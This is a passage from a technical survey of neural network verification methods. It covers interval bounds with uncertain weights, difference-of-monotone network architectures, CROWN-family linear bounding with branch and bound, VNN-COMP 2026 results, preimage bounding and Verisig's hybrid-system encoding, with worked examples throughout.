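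The comparison omits simple interval arithmetic, which can be tighter than the corner formula when weights are uncertain. For a product wx with w and x both in [−1, 1], each factor is the derivative with respect to the other, so both derivatives have uncertain sign and the formula gives [−3, 5]. Multiplying the two intervals gives the true range, [−1, 1]. For one-layer networks, ESIP's bounds are the same as those of interval arithmetic, and the table shows equal widths for ESIP and Meyer's method. This would make sense if Meyer's code also intersects its boxes with those of interval arithmetic, a step missing from the published algorithm. The same step would account for the perfect SiLU scores in the earlier experiments.

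In Meyer's tests on SiLU networks, which ESIP cannot handle, running time grew roughly as n³L³ and memory as n³L², where n is the width and L the number of layers. Analyzing a network with ten layers of 100 units, and hence 101,000 uncertain parameters, took 47 minutes and 0.9 gigabytes of memory.

Xu, Shi and colleagues had already treated weights as uncertain in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), so the problem was less new than Meyer believed. Their software represents a network as a graph of operations, with both weights and inputs as starting nodes, and computes linear bounds with respect to any of them. They used it to train a network whose loss provably changes little under small changes to its weights. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (2020) used networks with interval weights as simplified stand-ins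 for ordinary networks.

Later work has applied weight intervals to training. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) computes output bounds that hold for all weights and biases in given intervals, and uses them to limit the damage from tampered training data. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) encloses all the networks that training could produce if up to k training examples were different. It then uses interval bound propagation to pass a fixed test input through the interval weights and bound the loss of every network in the set. Here the initial state is a single point, and all the uncertainty enters through the steps.

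Exact answers are probably much harder to obtain when the weights are uncertain than when they are known. Weights can differ from their intended values when a memory fault flips a bit or analog hardware stores them imprecisely. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) asks whether some weights in given intervals, together with some permitted input, can produce an unsafe output. If every activation is the identity and the weights are known, a linear program answers this question in polynomial time. Wurm proves that uncertain weights make this case as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder. The problem is equally hard for very narrow intervals and for ReLU networks.

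The difficulty comes from multiplying an unknown weight by an unknown activation. Wurm's proof uses such products to encode equations. With the input fixed at 1, a connection with weight a produces the value a. A second connection, with weight q, multiplies this value to give qa, and a third connection that shares the weight q runs directly from the input and produces q. Requiring q = b and qa = 1 at the output forces ab = 1. Sums such as a + b = c are linear conditions on the outputs. Equations of these two types, with each unknown restricted to an interval, are enough to make the problem this hard.

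The proof requires weights that occur on two connections, as weights in convolutional layers do. Wurm leaves open the case where each weight has its own interval and occurs only once, and the case of a single faulty weight. Still, the result implies that the mixed-integer programs used for known weights cannot be extended to a polynomial-size encoding of Wurm's problem unless the two complexity classes coincide. This limit does not apply to Meyer's algorithm because it only over-approximates the output set.

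## Networks trained so that two evaluations bound the output

Meyer's algorithm loses precision wherever it cannot determine the sign of a derivative, and a deep network can have many such derivatives. Fingerhut and colleagues avoid the problem by building the network from two parts whose outputs never decrease when an input increases. Evaluating both parts at two opposite corners of the input box then bounds the output, however deep or wide the network is.

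### The difference of two monotone networks

The network computes

Φ(x) = Φ₊(x) − Φ₋(x),

where Φ₊ and Φ₋ are monotone networks. To make them monotone, Fingerhut and colleagues use only activations that never decrease, and replace every weight matrix W by |W|, the matrix of its absolute values. If x ≤ x′ in every entry, the outputs of such a layer are in the same order. The next layer preserves this order even if it is wider or narrower, so changes of dimension cause no difficulty.

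The function d(a, b) = Φ₊(a) − Φ₋(b) is a decomposition function for Φ, because both subnetworks are monotone. For every x in the box with lower corner l and upper corner u, it follows that

Φ₊(l) − Φ₋(u) ≤ Φ(x) ≤ Φ₊(u) − Φ₋(l).

Each subnetwork runs once at l and once at u, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of Φ.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest bounding method, computes the same interval for this network. Because no weights are negative, a layer's lower bounds are its outputs at the lower bounds of its inputs, and likewise for the upper bounds. The method is therefore exact inside each subnetwork. It loses precision only in the final subtraction, which combines the value of Φ₊ at one corner with the value of Φ₋ at the other.

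Engineers usually build monotone networks for other reasons, for example so that a higher salary never reduces the loan an applicant is offered. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, 2026) train them for a related use in verification, as safety certificates for monotone physical systems.

The sign constraint restricts what a network can learn. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) explains that a network with non-negative weights and only ReLU activations is always convex, so its slope can never shrink as an input increases. The paper solves this by mixing three activations in each layer: ReLU, its reflection −relu(−z), and a bounded function. Fingerhut and colleagues do the same, with tanh as the bounded function. The tanh units may be unnecessary, because *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*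 (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) proves that four layers can approximate any monotone function if the activations alternate between those that level off on the left, like ReLU, and those that level off on the right, like its reflection.

### One function, two intervals

The width of the interval depends on which pair of monotone functions represents Φ. Fingerhut and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its true range is [0, 1].

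| Φ₊(x) | Φ₋(x) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 max(x − 1, 0) | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

If Φ₊(x) = x, Φ₊ keeps rising after x = 1, so Φ₋ has to rise twice as fast to bring f down. If Φ₊(x) = min(x, 1) instead, Φ₊ stops rising where f starts to fall, and the interval is half as wide.

Two convex subnetworks could not produce this narrower interval. To match f up to x = 1, Φ₊ must have a slope of at least 1, and convexity keeps its slope at least that high beyond that point. Φ₋ must then have a slope of at least 2, as in the first row. Mixing activations therefore affects both the bounds and what the network can represent.

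Even the better pair gives an interval twice as wide as the true range. The lower and upper bounds always add up to Φ(l) + Φ(u), so every pair gives an interval centred at the average of the network's outputs at the two corners. Both outputs are 0 here. An interval centred at 0 that contains the peak value of 1 must also contain −1, so no pair can improve on [−1, 1].

### The total-variation bound

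Fingerhut and colleagues prove that no pair of monotone functions with difference Φ gives an interval narrower than the total variation of Φ over the box. A chain is a finite sequence of inputs in the box, each at least as large as the previous one in every coordinate. The total variation is the largest sum of absolute changes in the output along any chain, or the limit of such sums if no chain attains it.

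The proof compares the changes in Φ with those in its two parts. Between consecutive points of a chain, neither Φ₊ nor Φ₋ can fall, so Φ changes by at most the sum of their rises. Adding these inequalities along the chain bounds the variation by

(Φ₊(u) − Φ₊(l)) + (Φ₋(u) − Φ₋(l)),

which is the width of the interval. In the example, the chain 0, 1, 2 gives changes of 1 and 1. The total variation is 2, exactly the width of [−1, 1].

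Some pair always attains the limit. Let v(x) be the total variation between l and x. The pair

Φ₊ = (v + Φ)/2, Φ₋ = (v − Φ)/2

has the difference Φ and the sum v. Both functions are monotone because v rises by at least as much as Φ changes. For the example, v(x) = x, and the formulas give min(x, 1) and max(x − 1, 0). Yang and colleagues had already built decomposition functions from the total variation of a function of one variable, but they used all of v as the increasing part. For the example, this gives the wider interval, [−2, 2].

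The total variation can exceed the width of the true range because it adds up every rise and fall, while the width depends only on the highest and lowest values. For a function of one input, the two are equal only if the function never changes direction within the box.

In the 2-3-1 example network, with x₁ and x₂ in [1, 2], the derivative of the output y with respect to x₂ is never below −1. The function y + x₂ is therefore monotone, and y = (y + x₂) − x₂ is a difference of monotone functions. Evaluating both functions at the corners (1, 1) and (2, 2) gives a lower bound of 2 − 2 = 0 and an upper bound of 4 − 1 = 3. Along the chain (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), the output goes from 1 to 3 to 2, a total variation of 3. No difference of monotone functions can therefore give an interval narrower than [0, 3], although the true range is [1, 3].

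Meyer's corner formula finds the true range here using the decomposition function d(a, b) = a₁ + relu(a₁ − b₂). The total-variation limit does not apply because d is not a function of a minus a function of b. But more general decomposition functions can be hard to evaluate. Abate, Dutreix and Coogan (2020), in *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances*, note that every discrete-time system has a decomposition function that gives tight bounds for a single step, but that evaluating it requires computing a reachable set.

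The example also shows why the method does not help with existing networks. To write y as a difference, we had to bound its derivative, which is the kind of computation the new architecture avoids. An engineer who wants the two-evaluation bound has to train a new network in this form.

### Adding the width to the training loss

The width of the interval is a simple function of the weights, so training can reduce it directly. For an input x with the correct answer t, the loss is

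‖Φ(x) − t‖² + β · (width of the interval for the box from x − ε to x + ε).

With several outputs, each has its own pair of subnetworks, and the loss adds up the widths of the output intervals. The vector ε sets the size of the box, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A training step evaluates the network three times, once at x and once at each of the two corners. The set-based training of Koller and colleagues also penalizes the size of the output set, but it must pass a zonotope through every layer.

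The sign constraint complicates training because non-negative weights cannot cancel each other in a sum, so with the usual initial weights the signal can grow from layer to layer. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore scale the average initial weight by 1/n_{k−1} instead of the common 1/√n_{k−1}. They enforce the constraint by letting the optimizer adjust W freely and using |W| in the network. When they instead set negative weights to zero at regular intervals, about a third of the weights ended up at exactly zero, and R², the share of the variation in the data that the predictions explain, fell from 0.98 to 0.76.

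To measure the effect of the penalty, three-layer networks were trained on two tasks. The first is to approximate the function sin x + 0.3 sin 3x + 0.05x on [−3, 3], where it has six local extrema. The second is to predict the levels of two connected tanks four seconds ahead. Tightness in the table is the width of the computed interval divided by the width of the range found by sampling, so 1 is ideal.

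| β | Function: R² | Function: tightness | Tanks: R² | Tanks: tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.82 | 1.000 | 1.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 1.02 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 1.004 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 1.00 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.939 | 1.00 | 0.865 | 1.00 |

With β = 0.05, the average interval width is within 0.5 percent of the total-variation limit on both tasks, with almost no loss of accuracy. Once the intervals are this tight, a stronger penalty can narrow them only by flattening the function, which lowers accuracy.

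The tank task suits the method unusually well because, with a constant inflow, a higher level in either tank never leads to a lower level later, so the function to be learned is itself monotone. Eight-layer networks had a tightness of 1.08 when they predicted the levels and 1.37 when they predicted the change in the levels, which need not be monotone.

### Accuracy and comparison with other verifiers

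Fingerhut and colleagues compared their architecture with ordinary networks of nearly the same number of parameters on the scalar function, the tanks and a pendulum. The mean R² differed by at most 0.011, but even a difference this small can mean a much larger error. On the scalar function, the ordinary four-layer networks scored 0.9998 and the new ones 0.9895, so the new networks' squared error was roughly 50 times larger.

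They then applied several verifiers to the same mixed-monotone networks, trained on the scalar function without the width penalty. One verifier, α-CROWN, is a version of CROWN that also optimizes its linear bounds. The input varied by 0.05 in each direction.

| Layers | Two evaluations | Zonotopes | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.004 |
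| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

The two-evaluation intervals are loose for shallow networks but tighten with depth, and the paper does not explain why. At eight layers they are 5.1 percent wider than α-CROWN's, but this figure varies between training runs. For ten other eight-layer networks trained on the same function, they were 19 percent wider on average. The results also depend on the size of the input box. For those ten networks, zonotopes typically gave narrower intervals than the two evaluations when the input could vary by less than about 0.04.

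The speed advantage is clearer. In the verification library auto_LiRPA, the two evaluations of an eight-layer network took 0.21 milliseconds, compared with 54 for CROWN and 4,330 for α-CROWN. In CORA, they were 32 times faster than zonotopes. Interval bound propagation in auto_LiRPA took 2.35 milliseconds to compute the same interval as the two evaluations. That method needs only about twice as much arithmetic, so most of the elevenfold difference is probably software overhead, which may inflate the other ratios too. In theory, the ratio of CROWN's computation to that of the two evaluations is proportional to the width times the number of layers, so the gap should widen for larger networks.

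Fingerhut and colleagues also varied the number of inputs, using a function in which only two inputs have a nonlinear effect. With 20 inputs that could each vary by 0.5, their intervals had a tightness of 1.07, compared with 1.77 for zonotopes on ordinary networks. With 100 inputs, the figures were 1.17 and 360. The comparison at 100 inputs means little, because at least one of the ordinary networks had an R² below 0.9, which makes comparisons invalid under the criterion in the paper's appendix. In addition, only the new networks had been trained with the width penalty.

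All of these tasks are small regression problems, and each subnetwork has only 32 units per hidden layer. The experiments include no classifiers or ACAS Xu networks, so they do not show whether the architecture can match ordinary networks on harder tasks.

### Predicting many steps ahead

A network that predicts a system's next state can be applied to its own prediction, so that the output box of one step becomes the input box of the next. Fingerhut and colleagues did this with the tanks for up to 40 steps, using 60 starting boxes for each depth. For comparison, they passed zonotopes through ordinary networks trained on the same data.

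The boxes stayed close to the sampled reachable set, which shrank by a factor of more than 10,000 as the tanks settled. With three-layer networks, the zonotopes also remained finite, but their tightness measure rose from 1.3 to 4.3 over 33 steps. With eight layers, their median size passed one million after 11 steps. Results varied widely, and the size stayed below 10 in 19 of the 60 runs. Allowing ten times as many generators made the zonotopes smaller but did not delay when they became more than 100 times too large.

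Because the comparison changes both the network and the verifier, it cannot separate their effects. The tanks are also a favorable case for repeated boxes. If the network has learned a monotone map, the trajectories starting at the two corners bound all the others at every step. On a system that rotates its state, the boxes would lose precision at each step, as in the earlier example of the square turned by 45 degrees. Fingerhut and colleagues did not test them on such a system.

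The bounds also apply only to the network's predictions. To bound the levels in the real tanks, an engineer would have to add the network's prediction error at every step.

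## Linear bounds carried backwards from the output

The two-evaluation bound works only for networks built for it. For existing networks, the most successful verifiers carry linear bounds layer by layer from the output back to the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, CROWN. It bounds one linear function of the output at a time, such as the difference between a classifier's score for the correct class and its score for another class.

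### A lower and an upper line

CROWN replaces each activation function by two straight lines, one below it and one above. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the lines are

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. As with zonotopes, a ReLU whose input never changes sign needs no approximation. Zhang and colleagues choose the α that leaves the smallest area between the lower line and the ReLU. This area is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, so they set α = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and α = 0 otherwise.

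The sigmoid and tanh curves bend upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. On an interval where the curve bends only one way, one bounding line is a tangent and the other joins the two end points. If the interval contains zero, each bounding line passes through one end point and is tangent to the curve at another point, which is found by binary search.

### Substituting backwards

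Let a(k) be a row of n_k coefficients such that y ≤ a(k)·x(k) + constant. At the last hidden layer, a(L−1) is the output's row of W(L), and the bound is exact. To go back through layer k, the algorithm first replaces each activation by one of its lines. For an upper bound it takes the upper line where the coefficient in a(k) is positive and the lower line where it is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. It then substitutes W(k)x(k−1) + b(k) for the inputs of the activations. If s(k) holds the slopes of the chosen lines, the new row is

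a(k−1) = (a(k) ⊙ s(k)) W(k),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The biases and the intercepts of the lines go into the constant. The row goes from n_k entries to n_{k−1}, so its length changes with the state's.

At the input, the bound is a linear function of x(0). Its maximum over a box is at a corner determined by the signs of the coefficients, so the last step needs no linear program. A similar formula gives the maximum when the permitted inputs form a ball in another norm.

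In the example network, with x₁ and x₂ in [1, 2], the row starts as (1, 1, −1). The first and third units are always on. The middle unit's input ranges from −1 to 1, so its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The slopes turn the row into (1, ½, −1), and multiplying by the first weight matrix gives (1.5, −0.5). Hence

y ≤ 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5,

which is at most 3, the true maximum. For the lower bound, the middle unit contributes α(x₁ − x₂), so y ≥ (1 + α)x₁ − αx₂. The minimum is 1 − α, at the input (1, 2).

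| Lower slope α | Linear bound | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | y ≥ x₁ | 1 |
| ½ | y ≥ 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 0.5 |
| 1 | y ≥ 2x₁ − x₂ | 0 |

Here u equals |l|, so Zhang and colleagues' rule sets α = 1 and gives the interval [0, 3], which is looser than the zonotope's [0.5, 3]. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, uses the same slope for both lines, here ½, and gives the same interval as the zonotope.

The rule usually helps on larger networks. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest image disturbance that each method could certify as harmless. On a network with seven layers of 1,024 units each, CROWN certified disturbances 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin did, and took less than twice as long.

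### The link to the adjoint equation

Control engineers use a similar recursion, the adjoint equation p(k−1) = A(k)ᵀp(k), for a linear time-varying system x(k) = A(k)x(k−1). It keeps p(k)·x(k) the same at every step, so a linear function of the final state becomes a linear function of the initial state. CROWN's coefficients satisfy this equation if A(k) is W(k) with its rows scaled by the slopes s(k). The gradient in backpropagation also satisfies it if s(k) is replaced by the slopes of the activations at one particular input.

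Unlike both, CROWN uses slopes that depend on the signs of the coefficients. The linear system therefore depends on which function of the output is being bounded, and it usually differs between that function's upper and lower bounds.

Zhang and colleagues describe their procedure as back-propagating to the input layer and don't mention adjoint equations in their derivation, so the comparison is an interpretation of their formulas. Optimization theory supports it. The adjoint variables are Lagrange multipliers, as in the derivation of backpropagation, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, cite an earlier proof that CROWN's free slopes correspond to multipliers too, those of the linear program that relaxes every ReLU to a triangle.

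### A backward pass for every hidden neuron

The two lines for a neuron depend on l and u, so the algorithm needs these bounds before it can pass through that neuron's layer. Interval bound propagation could supply them, but its bounds can be loose, which would make the lines loose too. CROWN therefore treats each hidden neuron as an output and runs a backward pass from it to the input. It processes the layers from first to last because a pass from layer k needs the bounds of all earlier layers.

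The time needed to compute CROWN's bounds grows as m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons each, so doubling the depth quadruples it and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. Evaluating an ACAS Xu network once takes 13,000 multiplications by weights. Computing all of CROWN's bounds for it takes about 2.8 million, less than 5 percent of which occur in the passes that start at the outputs.

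The computation for a zonotope pass grows equally fast if the program never reduces the number of generators. However, the backward direction has an advantage in precision. A zonotope program chooses a neuron's slope before processing the later layers, whereas a backward pass reaches the neuron with a coefficient for how the output depends on it. In Meyer's tests, CROWN's lead over mixed-monotonicity bounds grew with depth.

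### Optimizing the slopes

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for good values and stop at any point. Xu and colleagues search by gradient descent or ascent, in a method now known as α-CROWN. In the example, the lower bound is 1 − α, so the optimizer lowers α to 0, which gives the true range, [1, 3].

If x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1] instead, all three units can switch. The area rule sets every lower slope to 1 and gives the interval [−3, 4]. Optimizing the slopes narrows it to [−1, 3], while the true range is [−1, 2].

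The remaining error comes from the triangle relaxation itself. For fixed l and u, the best slopes give exactly the bound that a linear program would find. But α-CROWN can also optimize the slopes in the passes that compute l and u, which tightens the triangles, while the linear program keeps l and u fixed. Xu and colleagues point out that α-CROWN can therefore give tighter bounds than the linear program. It also runs on graphics processors, which ordinary linear programming solvers use poorly.

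Ideally, each hidden neuron would have its own set of slopes for all the neurons before it. For L layers of d neurons, this requires on the order of L²d² slopes. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reduces this to the order of L²d by sharing one set among the neurons of a layer.

### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose to decide a property, the verifier can split the problem, using a procedure called branch and bound. It picks a ReLU that can be on or off and creates one subproblem for each case, so that the ReLU is linear in both. It then bounds the two subproblems, discards any in which the property holds, and splits the rest again until no subproblem is left or it finds a counterexample. Exact star set methods also split on the state of a ReLU, but they do so whenever a ReLU can be on or off, even if a looser bound would have decided the property.

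Suppose we want to prove that the example network's output never exceeds 2.5 on [−1, 1]². The optimized bound of 3 is too loose to prove this, so we split on whether the first unit is on or off. If it is on, y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 1, which is at most 2.5. If it is off, y ≤ 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2, which is at most 2. This one split proves the property, although the other two units can still switch between on and off.

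The order of the splits can make a large difference. A common rule, BaBSR, scores each neuron by quickly estimating how much the bound would improve if that neuron were split. A later rule, filtered smart branching, computes actual bounds for the few best candidates and picks the neuron that improves the bound most.

### Why the splits need multipliers

Plain CROWN with branch and bound is not complete, even for ReLU networks. Suppose the property is that y is at least 0.8 on [1, 2]². CROWN's lower bound with slope 1 is 0, so the verifier splits the middle unit. If this unit is off, y = x₁, which is at least 1. If it is on, y = 2x₁ − x₂, whose minimum over the square is 0, at (1, 2). But the unit is on only where x₁ ≥ x₂, so (1, 2) is not in this subproblem. CROWN cannot use that condition, because its last step minimizes over the whole input box. No ReLU is left to split, so the property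 remains undecided.

Xu and colleagues fix this by calling a linear programming solver, but only when they have to. Wang and colleagues instead add the condition to the backward pass with a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0. Wherever the middle unit is on, β(x₁ − x₂) is zero or positive, so subtracting it gives another valid lower bound:

y ≥ 2x₁ − x₂ − β(x₁ − x₂).

With β = 1, the right-hand side is x₁. This is at least 1, which proves the property. In a deeper network, the multiplier changes the coefficient of the split neuron's input, and the backward pass carries this change to the network's input. A pass therefore takes about as long as before. This method, called β-CROWN, optimizes β together with the slopes.

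The program can also use the multipliers to detect contradictory splits. If a subproblem on [1, 2]² required x₁ + x₂ to be negative, the program could add β(x₁ + x₂) to its lower bound. This term is at least 2β, so the bound rises without limit as β grows, which proves that the subproblem contains no inputs.

Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete. A network has finitely many ReLUs, and once the verifier has split all of those that can switch, every layer is linear in each subproblem and the best β gives the exact minimum. Soundness holds for any β ≥ 0, even if the optimizer stops early, but the completeness proof assumes that the optimizer finds the best β. In the worst case, the number of subproblems still doubles with every ReLU. For a smooth activation such as tanh, splitting shortens the interval but never makes the function linear, so the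 completeness proof doesn't apply.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on convolutional networks that classify small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with 100 properties per network and a limit of one hour per property. The table compares three verifiers on two of the networks. All three use BaBSR or a variant of it to choose their splits.

| Verifier | Base: time, subproblems, unfinished | Deep: time, subproblems, unfinished |
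|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 2,368 s; 1,021; 36% | 2,750 s; 401; 39% |
| Xu and colleagues | 695 s; 119,523; 17% | 106 s; 2,455; 1% |
| β-CROWN | 226 s; 509,609; 6% | 6.1 s; 205; 0% |

On the Base network, β-CROWN was faster than linear programs even though it processed about 500 times as many subproblems, because a graphics processor can bound many of them at once. On the Deep network, it needed a twelfth as many subproblems as the verifier of Xu and colleagues, which suggests that the multipliers tightened the bounds. Filtered smart branching further reduced the average time on Base to 118 seconds.

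A verifier can also stop branch and bound early and keep the bound it has reached. On one small convolutional network for handwritten digits, CROWN alone proved that 15.8 percent of the test images were robust, in about 3 seconds per image. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved 72.7 percent, in 7 seconds per image. No verifier could prove more than 73.2 percent, because attacks succeeded on the remaining images.

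In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe the combination of linear bounds with branch and bound as the state of the art for a network on its own, and extend it to networks that control physical systems.

### The 2026 competition

The tool α,β-CROWN combines these methods. It adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation, and uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. At VNN-COMP 2026 it won both tracks. In the main track, 13 tools competed on 24 benchmarks with 467 networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and the best tool on each benchmark receives a score of 100. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400 and was first or joint first on 21 benchmarks. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, and PyRAT, a zonotope-based tool from the French research institute CEA-List,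 came third with 1,814. On the second track, α,β-CROWN solved all 245 cases.

The table shows the number of cases that the top three tools solved on some of the main track's benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Power grid predictions | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 |
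| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 |

Size alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which let only one pixel vary. The traffic sign networks have a hundredth as many parameters, but no tool proved any of their properties, and all the solved cases were counterexamples. These networks round their activations to +1 or −1, and this jump is hard to enclose between two lines.

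Another tool, ACT, solved all 200 vision transformer cases, far more than α,β-CROWN. This result is hard to judge because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so a tool could score well even if it wrongly reported properties as proved. ACT gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. α,β-CROWN gave one in the main track, on a benchmark designed to expose such errors.

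SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of branch and bound, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the designers of some benchmarks had left out properties that CROWN alone can prove.

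Some cases are still hard, even in one new benchmark of image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 5 percent of 60,000 properties of these networks within 1,000 seconds each, and 14 percent on one network. The designers chose 60 of these properties for the benchmark, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and no other tool solved more than 33.

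### Which inputs lead to a given output

Sometimes the output set is given and the goal is to find its preimage, the set of inputs that lead to it. For example, an engineer may want to find every input that triggers an alarm. Verification is a special case, since a property holds exactly when the preimage of the forbidden outputs is empty.

Passing the output set backwards one layer at a time produces unbounded sets as soon as a layer reduces the dimension. The last layer of the example network computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ from three hidden values, and the hidden states for which this sum is at least 2.5 form an unbounded half-space. In general, a weight matrix with fewer rows than columns maps some nonzero vector w to zero. The states v and v + tw then give the same output for every number t, so the preimage contains a whole line. ReLU makes this worse, because an output of 0 can come from any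 negative number.

Layers that raise the dimension cause the opposite problem. The first layer of the example maps a plane into three-dimensional space, so most points in that half-space come from no input.

A bounded input set keeps the preimage bounded. Without one, the example's preimage is unbounded, because on the line x₂ = 0 the output y is at least 2.5 for every x₁ from 1.25 upwards. With x₁ and x₂ in [1, 2], CROWN's upper bound on y is 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5. If y is at least 2.5, this bound must be too, so the input lies in the triangle with corners (5/3, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The true preimage, found by exact splitting, is the smaller triangle with corners (1.75, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 1.5).

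The output condition can also tighten the bounds on the hidden neurons. Kotha, Brix and colleagues use this idea in the INVPROP algorithm, which they present in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023). To find the lowest value of the middle unit's input x₁ − x₂ when y is at least 2.5, take a multiplier γ ≥ 0 and minimize

x₁ − x₂ + γ(2.5 − y)

over the whole box. The added term is never positive for the inputs of interest, so the result is a valid lower bound for them. Replacing y by its upper bound and setting γ = 2/3 gives (4 − 2x₂)/3, which is never negative on the box. The middle unit is therefore on for every input in the preimage, and there y = 2x₁ − x₂. A second pass then finds the preimage exactly. On larger networks a few passes rarely settle every neuron, and INVPROP can be combined with branch and bound. The multiplier works in the same way as β, except that the condition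 applies to the output instead of a split neuron. The input refinement in CORA pursues the same aim with zonotopes.

These methods compute sets that contain the preimage. Lower bounds on y give sets that lie inside it, because any input whose lower bound is at least 2.5 must produce an output of at least 2.5. Xiyue Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska build unions of polytopes this way in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023). The best slope depends on the purpose. In the example, α = 0 gave the best lower bound on y over the whole box, but here it gives the condition x₁ ≥ 2.5, which no permitted input meets. With α = 1, the condition is 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2.5, which describes the preimage exactly.

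## Verisig: layers as modes of a hybrid system

The verifiers described so far treat each layer as a single step. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) spreads that step over one unit of artificial time and describes it with a differential equation. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues wanted to verify networks that control physical systems, such as cars. Existing programs could already follow a set of states through smooth motion and sudden switches. If the network has the same form as the physical system, one such program can analyze both together. A mixed-integer encoding cannot do this for most physical systems, because it allows only linear constraints.

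### Hybrid systems

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden changes. It has finitely many modes and a list of continuous variables, and each mode has its own differential equations for the variables. A guard is a condition on the variables that lets the system switch from one mode to another. A reset gives the variables new values at the switch. Each mode can also have an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system is in that mode.

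A bouncing ball is a hybrid system with one mode, in which the ball moves under gravity. The guard is true when the ball is at height zero and moving downwards, and the reset reverses its velocity. A thermostat needs two modes, one in which the room warms and one in which it cools, with temperature thresholds as guards.

### A sigmoid as the end of a trajectory

The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) has the derivative σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). Fix a number x and let g(t) = σ(tx). By the chain rule,

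dg/dt = x g(1 − g), with g(0) = 1/2.

At t = 1, g equals σ(x). A program can therefore find σ(x) by following this equation for one unit of time, without computing an exponential.

Suppose the example network has sigmoids instead of ReLUs. At the input (2, 1), the first hidden unit receives x₁ + x₂ = 3, so its equation is dg/dt = 3g(1 − g). The value of g starts at 0.5, reaches 0.818 at t = 0.5 and ends at 0.953, which is σ(3).

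The same equation can propagate a set of values. If x₁ and x₂ range over [1, 2], the middle unit receives a number between −1 and 1. The unit's set of possible values starts as the single point 0.5, widens to [0.378, 0.622] at t = 0.5, and becomes [0.269, 0.731] at t = 1, which is the only interval the network uses.

For tanh, the function g(t) = tanh(tx) satisfies dg/dt = x(1 − g²) with g(0) = 0. This method does not help with ReLU, because relu(tx) equals t·relu(x), so the rate of change is relu(x), the number we wanted to compute.

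### From layers to modes

Ivanov and colleagues give each neuron two variables, its weighted sum z and its activation g. They add a clock t and a variable u for the network's output. For a network with L layers, of which the last is linear, the hybrid system works as follows:

1. It starts in mode 0, which takes no time, with the network's inputs stored in the variables g.
2. When it enters mode k, for k = 1, …, L − 1, a reset sets z to W(k)g + b(k), using the old values of g. It then sets every g to 1/2 and the clock to 0.
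3. In mode k, every z stays constant and every g follows dg/dt = zg(1 − g). When the clock reaches 1, the guard allows the next switch.
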